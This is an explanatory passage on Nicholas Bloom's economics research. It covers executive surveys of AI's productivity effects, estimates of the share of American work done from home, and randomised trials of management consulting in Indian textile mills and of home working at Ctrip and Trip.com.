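Bloom planned to repeat the survey in June 2026 and every six months after that. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes a newer British figure from the Bank of England's November report, in which firms on the panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years. The equivalent figure in the earlier survey was below 0.3%, so reported gains are growing but still small.

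Other executives have reported much larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (March 2026). Their *AI Survey Appendix* gives an average gain in labour productivity from AI of 1.8% in 2025, with 3.0% expected in 2026. American executives in Bloom's survey reported 0.24% over three years.

The results may differ more because of the questions asked than because one group was better informed, since the two studies share an author, Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed, and both mostly ask finance chiefs. Bloom's survey asked about sales per employee. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much of a gain they credited to AI, and found that it was larger than the measurable gain, probably because extra revenue takes time to arrive. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time may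 feel more productive, but the firm's sales per employee won't change until it sells more or employs fewer people. If so, the smaller number is the better guide to AI's effect on measured productivity so far. The larger one may be an early sign of future gains, or it may only reflect executives' enthusiasm.

### Why Bloom asks managers about the future

Bloom turned to executives because experts disagree so widely about AI's effect on the economy. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could raise economic growth to 10% to 20% a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a friend and co-author of Bloom's, predicted a total gain of about 0.5% over ten years. Bloom told the San Francisco Fed that forecasts for a new technology might normally differ by 50% or 100%, but these differed by something like 10,000%.

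In a talk at Princeton in February 2026, Bloom concluded that managers' expectations may be the best data available for forecasting AI's effects, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*. Past technologies are a limited guide if AI is radically different from them, and nobody knows enough about every industry to forecast them all. But managers know something about their own industries, as the finance chief of a chain of dental surgeries does about dentistry.

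Bloom's other reason is that he expects obstacles inside organisations to matter more than the technology over the next three years. Stanford's economics department gets about 700 applications for its PhD programme, with thousands of reference letters, and Bloom thinks AI would be ideal for helping to sort them. The university doesn't allow it, partly because it fears bad publicity. Executives know about obstacles like this, which people who build AI are often unaware of. Bloom said he would rather ask the technologists for a ten-year forecast.

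"I don't think our data's hugely reliable," Bloom told the San Francisco Fed, though he couldn't think of a more reliable way to get it. Surveying thousands of executives should cancel out most individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all share. Their record in forecasting sales is only modestly reassuring, because firms have years of experience with their own sales and very little with AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reported that management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

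Even so, the survey changed Bloom's mind. He had argued that ideas are getting harder to find, but he now gives AI about a fifty-fifty chance of ending the long decline in productivity growth. The American forecast implies that AI would add three-quarters of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while the four-country average is less than half a point. Bloom puts current growth at 1% to 1.5% and said that AI would increase it by 50% to 100%. Based on the American forecast, the increase would be 50% to 75%, which would still be remarkable.

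Bloom is less worried about jobs, at least for the next three years. The American forecast implies about two million fewer jobs, which he compared with the roughly five million people who leave or lose a job every month. That comparison makes the loss look smaller than it is, because employers refill most of those five million jobs. A better measure is the forecast 1.2% cut in the workforce of existing firms, which new firms may partly or wholly offset.

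### How much work happens at home?

The Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which supplied the employees' answers on AI, began as a survey about working from home. Bloom, Barrero and Davis have run it every month since May 2020. Between 2,500 and 10,000 Americans aged 20 to 64 answer it online, and their responses suggest that they do more than a quarter of their work at home. The main government surveys of employment and time use give much lower figures.

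Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, set out the competing estimates on his economics blog:

| Survey | Method | What it measures | Share at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Arrangements and Attitudes | Online | Working days | 28.7% |
| Household Pulse Survey (Census Bureau) | Online | Home working by anyone in the household | 29.1% |
| American Time Use Survey | Visits and telephone | Days with at least six hours of work at home | 19.8% |
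| Current Population Survey | Visits and telephone | Hours worked | 14.3% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys count different things. The time-use survey leaves out days when someone works four hours at home and then goes to the office. Bloom and his co-authors leave out people who earned less than $10,000 in a previous year. Many of those people probably work part-time in shops and restaurants, so leaving them out should raise the estimate.

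The wording of the Current Population Survey may also matter, because it introduces its question with a few sentences about the pandemic. People who now routinely work from home may not think the question is about them. Decker accepts that this could lower the estimate, but only by about five points. The time-use survey, which draws on the same people and asks them to account for everything they did in the past 24 hours, still finds only about 20%.

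Decker thinks the main problem is who answers, because people who fill in online surveys may be more likely to work at home than others of the same age and education. Yotzov and colleagues report that Bloom's team, which ran the December 2025 wave, dropped people who failed attention checks and weighted the rest to match the population by age, sex, education and earnings. But weighting can't remove the difference Decker describes, because it exists within those groups.

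The Household Pulse Survey gives Bloom's side some support, because it produced almost the same figure without relying on people who had signed up to a survey platform. But it was also online and few people responded, so it may have a similar bias. In a 2025 paper that combined several sources, Barrero, Bloom, Shelby Buckman and Davis put the figure at about 27% of working days.

Decker argues that this is more than the American job market could plausibly support. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, but they counted teaching, which has since returned to classrooms. Decker had an AI model reclassify the occupations and got 25%. He concludes that the share of work done at home can't be higher than that.

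Hybrid jobs also add to the total number of days worked at home, which weakens this argument. A laboratory manager, for example, might need to be in the laboratory four days a week but write reports at home on Fridays.

His other example, hotels and restaurants, is harder to answer. The 2025 paper puts home working there at about 20%. The industry does employ accountants and marketing staff, but most of its workers cook, clean or serve customers, so it is hard to see how a fifth could be at home. Either some people misreport their industry or the survey reaches an unrepresentative sample of its workers.

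The true share is probably nearer 20% than 28%, perhaps a few points above 20% if shorter days at home are included. The monthly survey may still show fairly well how home working has changed since 2020, if its respondents are unrepresentative in roughly the same way each month.

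## Experiments inside companies: Indian textile mills and a Chinese travel agency

Surveys can show that well-managed factories are more productive, but not that good management is the cause. To test whether it is, Bloom and several co-authors randomly assigned Indian factories to two groups, changed the management of one group and left the other largely alone. If the groups in such a trial later differ by more than chance can explain, the change must be the reason. Bloom later used randomised trials to study working from home.

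### Consultants in Indian textile mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported the Indian trial in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They recruited 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, most with a few hundred workers, and gave them free consulting. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every firm. They then spent about four more months at 11 of the firms, helping managers adopt 38 standard practices, while the other six received no further help and served as a control group.

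One practice was to log quality defects. Woven cloth often comes off the loom with a broken thread or a stain, and the mills employed people to mend these flaws by hand. The consultants had workers record each defect every day, with its type and the loom it came from, and had managers meet to review the log. If one loom kept producing the same flaw, a mechanic could repair it so that workers didn't have to keep mending its cloth.

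The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing stocks of materials. Within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. Some summaries wrongly describe the 17% as a rise in profitability. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, gives a separate profit figure of about $325,000 a year per plant.

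Bloom and his co-authors concluded that the owners hadn't already adopted such profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of a practice, while others had heard of it but didn't believe it would raise profits. Owners whose cloth was no worse than their neighbours', for example, saw little reason to count its defects.

Badly run firms had survived here, though competition should eventually drive them out. The owners relied on relatives to supervise their plants, so even a well-run firm could grow only as far as the family's time allowed, which wasn't enough to take the badly run firms' business.

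The experiment had only seventeen firms, six of them in the control group. If one control firm had lost a big customer, the group's average would have moved. The researchers collected weekly records from each plant, which helps to separate real changes from ordinary ups and downs, but even a hundred weeks of records from one mill can't replace data from many mills. The firms had also agreed to let consultants in, and they all made similar products in the same region.

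The trial is therefore good evidence that basic practices can greatly improve a badly run factory. It is much weaker evidence of the gain an average firm could expect, even in India, and it can't separate the effects of the 38 practices. It also can't confirm Bloom's estimate of how much management contributes to productivity gaps between countries.

The researchers returned to the mills nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants, which suggests that they had not improved only because consultants were watching. Owners and managers most often blamed the lapses on managers leaving and directors running out of time.

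Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. This fits the idea that lack of information was the obstacle, since a family can easily copy what works in one of its factories to another but may never see inside a rival's.

The evidence on lasting performance is more limited. In the 2018 working paper, Bloom and colleagues reported a significant performance gap between treated and control plants. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business trials, puts the gain at 26.7% more looms per employee, after treated plants cut their workforce by a quarter. But in a World Bank brief on the same visit, Bloom and colleagues noted that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant on its own. Looms per employee is also a rougher measure than the original one because it is based on the number of machines rather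 than the cloth they produce.

### The Ctrip trial

Ctrip, China's largest travel agency, was paying rising rents for its Shanghai offices, and about half of its call-centre staff left every year. Working from home might help with both problems, but managers feared that the staff, whose average age was 23, would slack off without a supervisor in the room.

James Liang, Ctrip's co-founder and non-executive chairman, was also a doctoral student at Stanford's business school. He persuaded the company's executives to run a trial. Bloom, Liang and colleagues published the results in *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015).

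Of the 994 employees in the airfare and hotel departments, 503 volunteered to work from home. To qualify, they needed six months' service, broadband and a room of their own to work in, which left 249. At a public ceremony, Liang drew a ball from an urn to decide whether people with even or odd birthdays would work from home. He drew even, so 131 people worked from home four days a week, while the other 118 stayed in the office for all five.

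The trial lasted nine months, from December 2010 to August 2011. Both groups worked the same shifts with the same equipment and pay rules, and a central server assigned the calls.

Among the 134 employees who took orders by phone, those working at home answered 13% more calls a week. About nine percentage points of the gain came from spending more minutes of each shift on the phone, and the rest from handling more calls per minute. People at home took shorter breaks and fewer sick days, and traffic no longer made them late. They also said home was quieter, so they didn't have to ask customers to repeat themselves as often.

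Most of the 13% increase, then, came from more time spent working rather than faster work. Output per minute, which is closer to what economists mean by labour productivity, rose by only 3% to 4%. The extra effort may have depended on how Ctrip paid its staff. Bonuses made up nearly half of their combined basic pay and bonus, and the home workers' earnings rose by almost 10%.

Bloom and his co-authors checked several other explanations. They found no sign that home workers rushed their calls. An outside team scored a random 1% of calls and found no drop in quality, and the share of calls that ended in a booking didn't fall. The office group didn't seem discouraged by losing the draw, since it performed much like similar employees at Ctrip's other call centre, in Nan Tong, which took no part in the trial.

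Without a control group, Ctrip would probably have misjudged the effect of home working. Business slowed during the trial, so the home workers performed worse than they had before it, but better than their colleagues in the office, whose performance fell more. Ctrip's managers told the researchers that an ordinary pilot scheme could have led them to conclude that home working had failed.

Over the nine months, 17% of the home group resigned, compared with 35% of the office group. Poor performers in the office group were especially likely to leave, which raised the average performance of those who stayed, so the true effect of home working on performance may be larger than the measured 13%. The effect on resignations would probably be smaller elsewhere, because no other call centre in Shanghai offered home working and anyone who wanted to keep it had to stay at Ctrip.

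The results on promotion are less clear. By September 2012, Ctrip had promoted 17 people from the home group and 23 from the office group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among people who performed equally well, home workers were about half as likely to be promoted as office workers. Supervisors may have overlooked people they rarely saw, or home workers may have missed the chance to learn how to manage others. Some may not have wanted a promotion that meant going back to the office.

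The evidence for the penalty is statistically weak because there were only 40 promotions in total. Comparing equal performers also loses part of the benefit of the lottery, because working from home changed how people performed. The result is a reason for concern, but it is much less certain than the fall in resignations.

When the trial ended, Ctrip let everyone choose between home and office. Two-thirds of the office group stayed in the office, although all of them had volunteered to work from home ten months earlier. About half of the home workers went back to the office according to the article's main text, but a table note gives the figure as 27 of the 110 who were still with the company. Either way, many people had changed their minds, mostly because they were lonely at home or expected to be.

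Home workers who had done relatively badly were the most likely to return to the office. The performance gap between home and office workers then grew to 22%, because those still at home were the people it suited, not because home working had become that much better for any given employee. The lesson for managers is to offer a choice after people have tried both, since even the volunteers couldn't predict whether they would like working from home.

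Ctrip estimated that each home worker saved it about $1,900 a year. Most of that, about $1,400, came from lower office and IT costs, while $260 came from lower staff turnover and $230 from better performance.

Executives hadn't tried it earlier partly because rivals could copy a success, and partly because a failure might have damaged their careers. Liang owned a large stake in the company and didn't have to worry about his career there, which helped get the trial started. But his stake also meant that one of the paper's authors had a financial interest in the company. This is less of a worry because Ctrip didn't fund the research or vet the article, and the authors released their data.

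Call-centre work suits home working unusually well because each person works alone and a computer counts every call. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledged that few jobs are so easy to measure, and the trial can't show how working from home would affect a team designing software.

### The hybrid trial at Trip.com

A decade later Ctrip, by then called Trip.com, ran a trial of hybrid work. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance, including 395 managers. From August 2021 to January 2022, the company let those born on odd-numbered dates work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays and required the rest to come in every day.

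Trip.com designed and ran the hybrid-working experiment, then invited Bloom and Ruobing Han to analyse the data. Liang was still the company's chairman, as The East is Read's *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* noted in its introduction to the study.

Only 518 people volunteered at first. Managers suspected that the others were afraid of looking unambitious, so in September the company added the remaining 1,094 to the trial. Those in this second group who were eligible to work from home used about 40% of their home days, which suggests that many had wanted the option but hadn't liked to ask. Volunteers used about 55%. In practice, the trial compared five days in the office with roughly four.

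Even this small change reduced resignations by a third, from 7.2% of the office group (59 of 820 people) to 4.8% of the hybrid group (38 of 792). If hybrid work had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred, so the finding is reasonably strong but not beyond doubt.

Resignations fell by 54% among women and 40% among non-managers, and didn't fall among managers. Yet women were less likely than men to volunteer. Bloom and his co-authors think women may worry more about what volunteering would signal to their bosses.

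Performance reviews didn't change. Trip.com grades employees from D to A every six months, and the researchers converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 5. They decided that a difference of half a grade would matter, which is a generous margin, and they could rule out a difference that large. In all four reviews over two years, the plausible range for the difference lay within about 0.15 of a grade in either direction.

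Trip.com extended hybrid work to all its staff in February 2022, so only the first of the performance reviews cleanly compares hybrid work with full-time office work. The last three mostly compare two groups that both had hybrid work. They can show whether starting six months earlier did lasting harm, but not the effects of two years of hybrid work.

The number of lines of code engineers wrote didn't change either, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 10%. They found no difference in promotions, although in two of the four periods they couldn't rule out a gap of two percentage points.

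Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce their own productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it increased their productivity by 1.0%. Other employees' average estimate rose from +0.7% to +1.6%. Opinions improved about as much in the office group as in the hybrid group, so people's own experience of working from home doesn't explain the change. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that seeing colleagues work from home was enough to change opinions. That seems plausible, though something else at the company could also have changed opinions in both groups.

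### Bloom's claims about home working

Bloom told SIEPR that hybrid work is "a win-win-win for employee productivity, performance, and retention". His trial supports only the claim about retention. Productivity and performance stayed about the same, which is still a good result for a company that wants to keep its staff.

In May 2026 he went much further and credited working from home, more than AI, with raising US productivity growth from about 1% to 2% a year. Two months earlier he had estimated current growth at only 1% to 1.5%, so even the size of the rise is uncertain.

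The timing fits, since home working spread in 2020 and lasted, and productivity growth picked up afterwards. AI looks like a weak alternative explanation so far, because the American executives in Bloom's survey reported almost no gain from it. But many other things changed in the same period, and timing alone can't show which was responsible.

Most of the move to home working also happened in 2020, so it should have produced a single jump in productivity around then, not faster growth years later. Bloom could reply that firms take time to reorganise, as factories did with electricity. He may be right, but because the length of the delay is unknown, almost any later acceleration would fit that explanation.

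The time saved by not commuting also supports Bloom's argument. Ctrip's employees spent an average of 80 minutes a day commuting, and avoiding the journey helped them start on time and fit in doctors' appointments. But official figures divide output by hours worked, which exclude commuting, so saving an hour on the train raises measured productivity only if people work better as a result or do some unrecorded work. Ctrip's home workers most often said they used the time for sleep, family and leisure, which are real benefits that don't appear in productivity statistics.

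One extra percentage point of growth a year for three years adds up to about 3%. If Americans do a quarter of their work at home, which is towards the high end of the estimates, and did none of it there before, then for the claim to hold, work at home would have to be roughly 12% more productive than the same work in an office. Ctrip's volunteers did 13% more work per shift but only 3% to 4% more per minute, and Trip.com's graduates showed no measurable gain.

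The trials leave out some ways home working could help the whole economy. Companies can hire people who live far from any office, and some people can take jobs they would otherwise have to turn down. Firms also need less office space. At Ctrip this was the main reason total factor productivity, which counts buildings and equipment as well as labour, rose by an estimated 20% to 30%.

Comparisons between industries can pick up some of these effects, but their results conflict. John Fernald and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed, in *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?* (2024), found that industries suited to remote work had done neither better nor worse than others since 2020. Sabrina Pabilonia and Jill Redmond of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) found that total factor productivity grew faster in industries where remote work had increased more. Working from home has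 probably raised American productivity somewhat, but a full percentage point a year looks too high.

Working from home may also have drawbacks that take years to appear. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). Engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their code, an advantage that largely disappeared when the offices closed. But sitting together also led engineers to write less code, especially senior engineers, who did much of the teaching. A company that sends everyone home may therefore get more output at first and have less skilled staff later.

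This could hurt young graduates most, because they have the most to learn. If new recruits are harder to train remotely, employers also have less reason to hire them. The Trip.com trial can't show whether this happens, because the company excluded interns and people on probation, reasoning that they needed to learn on site. Participants were typically in their mid-thirties and had worked there for more than six years.

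This is a large part of Bloom's case for hybrid over fully remote work. A few days a week in the office leave time for training and new ideas, while days at home save commuting and make people less likely to quit. He and his co-authors expect their result to hold for two to four days a week in the office, but they aren't sure about one day or less. They also note that earlier studies of fully remote work often found that it reduced productivity. Ctrip, where employees worked four days a week at home, was an exception, though many of them got lonely.

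The Trip.com results suggest that a company that ordered hybrid staff back to the office five days a week would lose more people and get no better work from those who stayed. However, the trial measured the effect of granting home days, and people may react more strongly to losing them. A company could reasonably ask new graduates to spend more days in the office, provided that the people training them come in on the same days.
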